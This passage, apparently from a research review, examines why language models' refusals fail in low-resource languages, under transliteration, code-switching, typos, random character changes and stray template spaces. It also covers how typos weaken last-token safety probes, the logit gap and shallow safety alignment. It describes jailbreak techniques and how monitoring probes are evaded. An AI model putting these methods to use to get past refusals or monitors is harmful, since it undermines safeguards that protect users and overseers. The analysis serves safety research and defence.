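In both languages, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1 in each. But the harmful Swahili prompts score lower than the harmful English ones, and three of the four fall below the threshold. A threshold of 3.5 would catch all four, but if the model also used it for English, it would refuse the harmless English prompt that scored 4. The model needs either a separate threshold for Swahili or higher scores for harmful Swahili prompts. Real models have no such sharp cut-off, and their scores for harmful and harmless prompts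 overlap.

In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. When Aziz and colleagues added v to Qwen's activations, the model refused more harmful prompts, but they had to add more of v to reach the highest refusal rate in languages with fewer resources.

These results are compatible with the silhouette scores, which Wang and colleagues calculated from the distances between prompts. Prompts differ in topic, length and style as well as in harm, and all of those differences add to the distances. Two sets of prompts can therefore overlap heavily in overall distance but still differ consistently along one direction, and a weighted sum of the activations needs only that consistent difference to separate them.

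A more serious doubt is that a high AUC may partly reflect a difference in topic, because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and wording. The harmful ones came from collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions for training assistants. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper also goes further than their conclusion, which is only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

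### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

If the information is present but the scores are too low, a few examples in the language should be enough to correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this without retraining the models. They trained a simple classifier on prompts' scores along the main directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the high-resource languages. To adjust the classifier to a low-resource language, they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in that language. They then added v to the model's activations when the classifier labelled a new prompt harmful, to push the model towards refusing, and removed v when it labelled the prompt harmless.

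They measured success by selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The table gives the averages for the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 local examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

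With the local examples, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, did worse with the same data. CAST's average selectivity was 33.6, about the same as that of the unmodified models, and AdaSteer's was only 6.8 because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The new method had almost no effect on the models' accuracy on general knowledge questions in four of the languages. Qwen and Gemma had already improved a lot without local examples, which supports the idea that they could use what they had learned about harm in other languages, but Llama got worse until the local examples were added.

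The repair still left about a third of the harmful prompts unrefused, and the reasons differed between models. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly judged harmless, so a better classifier might fix most of them. In Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the classifier had correctly judged harmful but Qwen did not refuse even after the researchers added v. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Low scores along this direction cannot be the only cause of such failures.

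Aziz and colleagues also tested the method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in five Indonesian language varieties that native speakers wrote or edited. Refusal rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. This reduces the worry that the results depend on Google Translate. But the figures cover only harmful prompts, so they do not show how many harmless Indonesian requests the modified models would refuse.

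This repair requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to outsiders. Developers who can retrain a model have other options, such as adding translated examples to the safety data or using methods like LASA, which tie refusal to meaning shared across languages.

### Languages in which recognition also fails

*Minionese* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages across four resource levels. Each of its 385 harmful prompts is paired with a harmless one of the same structure and length. For instance, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group is paired with a request for a letter encouraging peace. A probe has to distinguish the two by their meaning, or at least by a few words, which is much harder than distinguishing a dangerous request from an unrelated everyday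 one.

Even so, the probes worked well in the first three resource levels, with an AUC of at least 0.85. The models still answered many harmful prompts in the third level, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. In Swahili, Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful prompts and Aya failed to refuse 95%. In these languages, the models therefore seem to recognise harmful prompts but fail to refuse them, similar to the failure that Aziz and colleagues describe. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5 in the later layers of all three models, which suggests that they also failed to recognise the harmful prompts.

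Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts in two of the same models, which conflicts with the findings in *Minionese*. One possible reason is that they used middle layers, whereas the *Minionese* probes came closest to chance in late ones, but the matched prompts in *Minionese* probably matter more. Activations may show that a Yoruba prompt is about weapons rather than cooking without showing whether it asks for violence or peace. Consistent with this, Qwen refused harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts at nearly the same rate. Testing Aziz and colleagues' direction on the matched prompts would help settle the question.

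*Minionese* also reports that the directions its probes used in English and in the lowest-resource languages were almost at right angles, and gives this as a reason why harm in those languages fails to trigger refusal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a few hundred prompts cannot determine a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and both work. The study also did not test this explanation by changing the activations. The relationship it found between the strength of the harm signal and that of the refusal signal was strongly negative in Aya and Llama but positive in Qwen.

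*Minionese* counts a reply as a success if a grading model did not classify it as a refusal, so its success rates also need caution. By this measure, attacks on Llama succeeded for 100% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu. The study excluded very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but not fluent replies to a misunderstood request. If the activations hardly distinguish violence from peace in Zulu, many of the replies may be harmless nonsense, like most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to Base64. The figures therefore cannot show whether useful harmful answers peak in the middle of the scale, as mismatched generalization predicts. All the prompts also came from Google Translate, which probably makes the most errors in the same languages.

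Ivanova extended Wang and colleagues' work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. This time the silhouette score was generally lower in languages where the model complied more often. It was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.046 in Bashkir and 0.065 in Tajik.

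When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the activations, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore still produce refusals in these languages, including for many Bashkir and Tajik requests that it had been answering. But the result does not show whether the model recognizes harmful requests in these languages, because adding the direction also makes a model refuse harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues' yoga example showed. Ivanova did not report how often that happened here.

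Directions that Ivanova calculated from the Bashkir and Tajik prompts had little effect on the model, even in those two languages. In Bashkir, the signal that most resembled English refusal appeared in a later layer than the one she used, so measuring a single layer can miss information elsewhere in the network. She tested only one model, and she checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker.

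Together, the studies suggest that when models comply with harmful requests in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, they have usually detected the harm but failed to refuse. In the languages that models handle worst, failure to detect the harm becomes a more important cause. The point where this shift occurs probably differs between models.

### Changing the script

Transliteration means writing a language's words in a different script. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, often spelling by sound and mixing in English. Because transliteration changes the characters but not the words, researchers can use it to separate the effect of script from the effect of language.

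For several languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, *Minionese* found that models refused far fewer harmful prompts when these were written in Latin letters. Aya failed to refuse 14% of the prompts in ordinary Korean and 98% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Llama's failure rate rose from 15% to 99% for Hindi, and it reached 97% for Chinese in Latin letters, even though Chinese is a high-resource language. For French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, the rate fell to about zero on some models. *Minionese* concludes that vulnerability to transliteration depends on a language's script rather than its resource level.

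The increases for Korean, Hindi and Chinese fit that conclusion, but the zeros are harder to explain. The researchers report rewriting Romance languages such as French in Cyrillic and all other languages in Latin letters. By that rule, Yoruba should have lost little more than its accents, yet Qwen's rate fell from 75% to 0%. Russian, which normally uses Cyrillic, was also an exception. In Latin letters, its rate on Qwen was 48 percentage points below the English baseline. That requires a baseline of at least 48%, but Wang and colleagues found that the same model answered only 9.6% of harmful English prompts. The low rates may therefore be partly due to how the study processed or graded the text.

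Korean in Latin letters is presumably rare in the safety data, and it also breaks into unfamiliar tokens, so mismatched generalization and the tokenization explanation both predict weaker refusals. *Minionese* argues that transliteration destroys the model's representation of harm, but its probe results are for ordinary translations. If the model could not read the romanized text at all, much of the 98% would be misunderstandings.

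### Mixing languages

Code-switching means using more than one language in the same sentence or conversation. It is normal in many African communities, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. They cite tests by Song and colleagues in 2025, in which prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's refusals up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40% of the time. The rates depended on how the prompt combined the languages and how distantly related the languages were.

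*Minionese* tested an artificial kind of code-switching that translates only the words that distinguish a harmful prompt from its harmless partner and leaves the rest in English. Llama failed to refuse 82% of the harmful prompts with Yoruba words, 85% with Zulu words and 46% with words in Guaraní, an indigenous language of South America. For Aya, the rates were 62%, 62% and 42%. Rates varied less with resource level than they did for full translations.

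The study suggests that mixed text disrupts how a model identifies a prompt's language, but it leaves a direct test to future work. A simpler explanation is that the translated words were the ones that made the request harmful. If the model could not interpret the Zulu words for inciting violence, the rest of the prompt would be a request for a letter to a group of people. The model might then write a friendly letter, which the study would count as a successful attack. Natural code-switching rarely puts all the harmful words in the language the model handles less well, so these rates are a poor guide to the risk to bilingual users.

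Small changes in wording can affect how a model responds even when the language and script stay the same. *Minionese* also translated prompts into another language, back into English and into the other language again. This raised Aya's rate in Korean from 14% to 51% and Llama's rate in Hindi from 15% to 48%. The study proposes that the rewording made the prompts sound more natural, but repeated machine translation can also soften or lose the harmful part of a request.

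### Words in more pieces

Tokenizers split words in low-resource languages into more tokens because their vocabularies contain few long pieces from those languages. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. They wrote two replies to each of thousands of opinions, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined, and measured which one the model assigned a higher probability. The models generated no text, so poor grammar could not affect the result.

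In all six models, agreement was more common in languages almost absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 in Sarvam-M, a model specialized for Indian languages. Shah and colleagues report that agreement also rose with the average number of tokens per word, and they treat a higher number as a cause.

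That correlation cannot separate the effects of tokenization and training, because languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word. Sarvam-M, for example, had almost no gap between high-resource languages and the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil. Either or both of two changes could explain this, because its developers had changed the tokenizer and the training data for its target languages.

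Shah and colleagues found that agreement in Qwen2.5-7B increased by 18.2 points on neutral topics and by 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities. If missing safety examples were the only cause, the increase should have been much larger for dangerous topics. The similar figures suggest that in the weakest languages, models lose much of what they learned from preference training, about safety and everything else.

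### Published figures for a commercial model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports safety tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

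These percentages combine all seven languages, so they could hide a gap between them. If each language counted equally, an overall rate of about 94.7% could mean that every language scored about the same, or that six scored 97% and one scored 81%. The card discusses weak results by subject, such as illegal drugs, but does not give these rates for each language. Under Aziz and colleagues' classification, four of the seven languages are high-resource and three are medium-resource, so the tests include none of the six low-resource languages in which the open models refused least.

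## Typos and random character changes

A typo changes a request much less than a cipher or a translation does, and both people and language models can usually still read the request. Typos are also common. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical mistakes. If a few wrong letters were enough to weaken refusals, many people would receive harmful replies without looking for them. The best-known evidence that typos weaken refusals comes from an experiment that changed both the letters and the number of tries.

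### Random changes to 450 requests

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 open models, all now old, on 450 harmful requests from an early version of *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). The requests cover 45 categories, from violent crime to unqualified legal advice, so the models answered a fair number of them even without any changes to the text, and not every answer was dangerous.

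A program made 25 random variants of each request for each of six kinds of change. Three kinds replaced, inserted or deleted single characters at random places. The other three added one string of random characters at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. The number of changed or added characters was 5% of the request's length, or ten characters in a 200-character request. The models always output the most likely next token, so each variant had only one possible reply. A grading model judged whether that reply complied with the original request.

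With the most effective kind of change, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3 Small and Qwen 2 7B each answered 11.6 to 21.6 percentage points more of the requests. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, answered 34.9% of the unchanged requests and at most 9.3 points more of the altered ones. Deleting characters was usually most effective. Deletions also look the most like real typos, because the random replacements and insertions often put punctuation marks and symbols inside words.

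Changing single characters generally worked better than adding a string. Averaged across the three kinds of each, single-character changes raised Llama 3 8B's rate by 12.1 points, while added strings raised it by 1.8. For Phi 3 Small, the gains were 20.2 and 6.8 points. Changing more characters tended to increase the gain, but longer strings made little difference. Vega and colleagues suggest that changes inside words disrupt the original request's tokens more than added strings do. This fits the tokenization explanation, since a string added at the end leaves those tokens almost intact. But missing letters also damage the words that name the harm, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

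Larger models tended to answer fewer of the altered requests. Part of this difference was unrelated to typos. Vicuna 13B's answer rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than Vicuna 7B's on unchanged requests, and on average 9.4 points lower on altered ones. But Phi 3 Medium answered more altered requests than the much smaller Phi 3 Mini, and Qwen 2 7B answered more than Qwen 2 1.5B.

### One try or twenty-five

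When a model always picks its most likely token, repeating an unchanged request produces the same reply. Changing a few characters produces a new reply, and a model that was close to answering may now answer instead of refusing. Vega and colleagues therefore mainly compared one try with the original text to 25 tries with altered text.

Extra tries raise the measured rate even if the typos have no effect on any single try. If each independent try has a 2% chance of getting an answer, 25 tries have about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

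The calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of being answered on each try. An average of 2% could also mean that the model always answers one request in 50 and never answers the others, in which case 25 tries would still get answers to only 2% of requests. Real requests probably lie between these extremes. Extra tries help most with requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

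Grading errors add up in the same way. A grading model that wrongly flags 1% of refusals as compliant will flag at least one reply in about 22% of sets of 25 refusals. Vega and colleagues checked 1,220 sets of replies by hand. Among the sets where they found no compliant reply, the grading model had flagged at least one reply in 19.7% of those with replaced characters, compared with 2.4% for unchanged requests. They therefore counted a request with replaced characters as answered only if the grading model flagged at least three of the 25 replies. For inserted or deleted characters, they required at least two. The gains above already reflect this stricter rule.

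The researchers also had the models pick tokens partly at random, so that an unchanged request could get 25 different replies. This helps separate the effect of typos from the effect of repeated tries. The table compares the percentage of requests answered under this method and when characters were deleted. "Fixed" means that the model always picked its most likely token.

| Model | Unchanged, 1 fixed reply | Deletions, 25 fixed replies | Unchanged, 25 random replies | Deletions, 25 random replies |
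|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 38.0 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 69.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 64.9 |

(A caption in the paper describes the unchanged figures as single replies. The account of the method specifies 25, however, and one random reply could hardly have raised Vicuna's rate from 41.3% to 76.7%.)

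Repeating the unchanged request raised Llama 3 8B's rate from 23.6% to 38.7%, almost as much as deleting characters had with fixed replies. For Qwen and Vicuna, repetition alone did better than deletion. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from having more tries. Deleting characters added 7.6 to 8.7 points over repetition alone for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, so for those models the altered text probably had some effect of its own. But deletion was the most favourable of the six kinds of change. Averaged over all six, altered requests did worse than repetition for every model in the table except Llama 2, where they did 1.3 points better.

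This comparison somewhat understates the effect of typos, because a request with deleted characters needed two flagged replies in 25 to count as a success, while an unchanged request apparently needed only one. When Vega and colleagues accepted one flagged reply for both, deletion's advantage over repetition grew to 16.4 points for Llama 2, 14.2 for Llama 3 and 18.7 for Phi 3. Those figures overstate the advantage, because the lower threshold also counts more grading errors. The true advantage for these three models probably lies between the two sets of figures.

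The study also measured the effect of a single altered try. Zephyr 7B, a model with little safety training, complied with 85.6% of the unchanged requests. When the researchers added five random characters at the end, it complied on 83.1% of single tries, but 93.8% of the requests got at least one compliant reply in 25 tries. The random characters did not make a single try more likely to succeed here, and the whole gain came from the number of tries. Later work on "best-of-N" methods, which try many random variants and keep any that succeed, found that success keeps rising as the number of tries grows.

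Someone who mistypes a request usually sends it once, so the relevant measure is the failure rate on a single try. A determined person can send many versions, with or without typos, so developers who want to limit that risk need a very low failure rate on every try.

### A single stray character

One extra character just before the model's reply can have a large effect. Chat software puts the user's message inside a template, which is fixed text that marks who is speaking and ends where the model's reply should begin. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found by accident that a space after the template could stop a model from refusing. They then tested eight older open models on 100 harmful requests.

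Vicuna 7B went from answering 3% of requests to answering 100%, and Mistral 7B went from 21% to 58%. Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 reached 3%. The researchers classified every reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, but they also read 80 of the replies and agreed with the classification for 74.

The cause appears to be how tokenizers handle spaces. A tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it, so a space rarely forms its own token. Lin and colleagues split 10,000 samples of web text with the models' tokenizers and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. Many of the affected models began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, when the extra space was present, though none had done so without it. Llama 2 already began every reply with a space, which may be why adding another did not harm it.

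A small training experiment supports this account. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 ordinary examples, but put a space in front of the examples for one copy. When the template ended in a space, that copy answered 23% of the harmful requests, while the other answered 99%. The copy trained with the space was still vulnerable to other stray characters.

Two of the three explanations together account for this result. An unusual token changes how the reply begins, as the tokenization explanation would suggest, and the refusal disappears because it depended on those first words, as shallow safety alignment predicts. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary typos. People who use a commercial chat service cannot edit its template, and a wrong letter in the middle of a message is much further from the start of the reply. The more likely danger is that an engineer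 running an open model leaves a stray space in the template and weakens its refusals for every user.

### How a typo changes the activations

David and colleagues measured how a typo changes the activations in three newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They chose typos that left the number of tokens unchanged so they could compare the activations position by position.

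At the mistyped token, the activations kept about the same length but turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. For comparison, the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° on average in the last layer of Llama. A large turn at the typo is not very surprising, because the typo changes the token. But the effect faded quickly, and about ten tokens later the change had fallen below 15% of its original size. In Llama's last layer, a neighbouring-key typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the activations at the end by only 4.7°.

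The typo still affects a detector that reads the activations too close to it. Some developers use probes to monitor requests, and many of them read only the last token of the user's message. David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama's activations for about 168,000 texts, roughly a third of them malicious. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages on clean text.

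They then added about three common errors to each message, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. The probe's hit rate on malicious messages fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, because most malicious and harmless messages still had very different scores. The extra misses were malicious messages whose scores fell below a strict threshold. Changing the threshold could not restore both the old hit rate and the old rate of false alarms.

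A more complex classifier that used the same token lost 12.5 points, so the weakness came from the choice of token rather than from the probe's simplicity. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost 0.5 points or less. The researchers also mistyped every second word, so that no two consecutive words were spelled correctly. In that test, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points and the two best whole-message probes lost about 3.8. A third whole-message probe, which gave every token equal weight, lost 16.8.

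In the most effective fix, David and colleagues placed a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained the probe to read at the end of it, away from the typos. Typos then lowered the probe's score by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 when they trained the original probe on misspelled text. The software can discard the added text before the model answers, so the user sees no difference.

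The probe did even worse on datasets that it had not trained on, where its average hit rate was only 38.9% without any typos. The 97.4% figure therefore probably overstates how well such a probe would work in practice.

These findings also affect how to interpret measurements of harmfulness inside a model. Aziz and colleagues, for example, measured harmfulness at the last token of the prompt. A misspelled request may score low there because the model did not recognize the harm, or because a typo near the end disturbed that one reading while the information remained elsewhere. The model can draw on every earlier token when it writes its reply, so a detector's failure to flag a misspelled request is weak evidence that the model will answer it.

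*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models also register the typos themselves. When Korean questions contained typos, the models' activations shifted in a consistent direction whether or not the answer was correct. That direction was separate from the one associated with wrong answers. The finding concerns question answering, and it is not yet known whether the same shift affects refusal.

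### Natural typing errors and recent models

Few studies have tested whether natural typing errors weaken refusals in recent models, while more have examined whether models understand text containing such errors. David and colleagues cite *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) among the evidence that models largely understand what a user wants despite ordinary errors. Other studies have examined changes aimed at the harmful words, including deliberate misspelling by sound, but accidental typos don't target particular words.

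David and colleagues ran one small test of refusal. They gave their three models 50 harmful requests, each written without errors, with about three errors, and with a typo in every second word. They tried each version once per model because the models always picked the most likely next token. A grading model then compared 294 pairs of replies, each with one reply to the clean version and one to a mistyped version.

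The decision to refuse changed in 27 pairs, or 9.2%. In 15 of them the model refused the clean request and answered the mistyped one, and in 12 it did the reverse. Most of the changes from refusing to answering occurred when every second word had a typo. In one example, Llama refused to help someone break into the Pentagon, but described the building's security measures in general terms when the question was full of errors.

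The net increase was three answers in 294 pairs, about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Typos therefore affected individual decisions much more than the overall rate. This helps to explain Vega and colleagues' results. If each set of typos can tip a borderline request either way, a study that makes 25 attempts and looks for successes will find many of the changes towards answering and ignore those towards refusal.

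The closest evidence for commercial models comes from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026). The paper used the current version of SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests and 20 rewritten versions of each. Six of the 20 change the writing style, including one that adds misspellings. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models answered, based on one reply per request.

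| Model | Original requests | Average of six writing styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 39.0 |

The writing style made little difference to the three commercial models and more difference to the small open ones. Latif and colleagues do not report misspellings separately, so small effects in other styles could hide a large effect in one. GPT-5.5's highest rate for any of the 20 rewrites was 26.1%, for slang, so misspellings cannot have raised its rate by more than about nine points. The Claude models' highest rates were far higher and were for a persuasion technique, so they do not provide a useful limit on the effect of misspellings.

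The rates for the commercial models are also less alarming than they look. The benchmark's grading model counts any reply that fulfils the request, even when the request is on a subject that some developers allow. Latif and colleagues had another model judge the replies to the original requests, and it flagged only 3.4% to 5.5% of them as unsafe.

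## Run-on text and the first words of a reply

In August 2025, news sites reported that one long, unpunctuated sentence could defeat a language model's safeguards. *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely*, published by heise online, credited the discovery to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group. According to the article, the safeguards do not activate in time without punctuation, so the model processes the entire prompt as a whole. If that were true, people who dictate their messages or never type a full stop would often get past refusal training by accident.

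The research behind the reports did not test this. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) took harmful requests from a standard collection and added short pieces of text that a program had selected to weaken refusals to the end of each one. The additions got harmful answers from many open models, but they worked unevenly on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and hardly at all on Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the additions were optimized, these results are little evidence about requests that someone happens to write as run-on sentences.

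The claim about punctuation comes from a smaller analysis in the same paper. Li and Liu examined one piece of added text token by token in each of three models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The tendency to refuse weakened during a sentence of the added text and could recover once that sentence ended. They inferred that safety training penalizes harmful text most heavily at sentence boundaries.

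That inference is weak. Li and Liu had no access to the reward models used in training, so they instead compared the model's score for each added token with its score for the same token after a neutral greeting. This shows that the model's predictions change after a full stop. That happens in any text, because a new sentence can begin in many more ways than an unfinished one can continue. Reward models also usually give one score to a whole reply rather than scoring each sentence.

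The news article's explanation of the mechanism is wrong in another way. A chat model processes the whole message before it generates the first token of its reply, whether or not the message has punctuation. It has no built-in check that runs at each full stop, so leaving out full stops can't delay one.

Palo Alto Networks' announcement, Unit 42's *Logit-Gap Steering*, does not mention punctuation or run-on sentences. It argues that developers should not rely on refusal training alone and should add external filters, which the company sells. It overstates one result, giving a success rate above 75% on GPT-OSS-20B, while the October 2026 version of the paper reports at most 50.4%.

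To test the press claim, researchers would need to give a model the same requests with and without punctuation, try each version the same number of times, and include harmless requests written both ways. Li and Liu's more useful contribution is a way to measure how close a model is to answering.

### The logit gap

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be picked, but every token has some chance.

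Li and Liu made one list of words typical of refusals, such as *Sorry*, and another of words that begin a helpful reply, such as *Certainly*. The logit gap is

Δ = (highest logit on the refusal list) − (highest logit on the helpful list),

measured at the first token of the reply. If those two tokens were the only options, the probability of a refusal would be

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The table shows the formula's results for several gaps. The last column is the chance of at least one helpful opening in 25 independent tries.

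| Logit gap | Refusal on one try | At least one helpful opening in 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 70.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | over 99.9% |

Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so these are not actual refusal rates. But the ratio between the two probabilities is e^Δ whatever the other tokens' scores are. With a gap of 3, the refusal token is about 20 times as likely as the helpful one, and with a gap of 1, only 2.7 times as likely.

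The effect of a smaller gap depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, narrowing the gap from 3 to 1 doesn't change the reply, because the refusal token is still the most likely. The reply changes only when the gap falls below zero. If the model picks partly at random, the same narrowing raises the chance of a helpful opening from about 5% to 27%. This is one reason Vega and colleagues got more answers to unchanged requests when the models picked tokens partly at random and had 25 tries.

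Li and Liu found that refusal training widens the gap between the scores of refusal tokens and helpful tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusal tokens also scored higher after harmful requests than after neutral ones. A wider gap makes a harmful answer less likely but still possible, and anything that lowers the refusal token's score or raises the helpful token's score makes that answer more likely.

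The size of the gap depends heavily on which tokens the researchers compare. With one method, Li and Liu found gaps of 2 to 4 for Llama, which correspond to refusal rates of 88% to 98% under the formula. With another, they found a median gap of 12.7, which would mean about three failures in a million. Gaps from different studies are therefore no easier to compare than attack success rates. Li and Liu also noticed that quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, can change the gap substantially, though they have not studied this systematically.

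Requests that ended with a smaller gap also got more harmful answers. Li and Liu call this a consistency check, because they had chosen their additions to close the gap. Showing that the gap predicts refusals in general would require text that wasn't chosen to close it, such as ordinary typos or translations.

The measure would need some changes for that purpose. A reply in Swahili does not begin with *Sorry* or *Certainly*. When Lin and colleagues left a stray space before the reply, many models began with a number, which is on neither list. Even in English, "I cannot help" and "I can help" both begin with "I", so the difference may appear only at the second token.

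### The case for shallow safety alignment

A gap at the first token matters mostly because models of the time usually did not switch to refusing later in the reply. The main evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no refusal training, with the chat versions, which did. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful.

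The chat models began most of their refusals with the same few words. Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. To test how much these openings mattered, the researchers wrote the first words of a refusal themselves and let each model continue. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful.

| Model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
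|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B, chat | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the most effective opening, the base version of Llama was almost as safe as the chat version, although nobody had trained it to refuse. It had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then help. A bare apology worked less well, perhaps because an apology can also introduce an answer. The share of Llama's replies that were harmful fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of the five openings was used.

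Refusal training could therefore take a shortcut. It could teach the model the first few words of a refusal and leave the rest to what the model already knew. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the answer's first token. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. Training can make the product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. But if something else supplies the first token, only the second factor matters, and it is still 0.9.

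To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models one token at a time. They used harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position, both models received the instruction and the answer so far and gave probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

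D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the models agree completely.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one for refusing and one for helping. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.0. If the chat model later gives them 60% and 40%, and the base model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.02. In both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

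This pattern alone does not prove that the chat models would continue a harmful answer. A reply can begin in many ways, so two models can disagree more at the start, and part of the pattern might also appear in harmless answers. The researchers therefore gave the chat models the beginning of a harmful answer. Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to 42.1% when it was given five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

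Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as shallow safety alignment predicts. But even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of Llama's continuations were not harmful. Either its refusal training had some effect beyond the opening, or some continuations were too poor to count as harmful.

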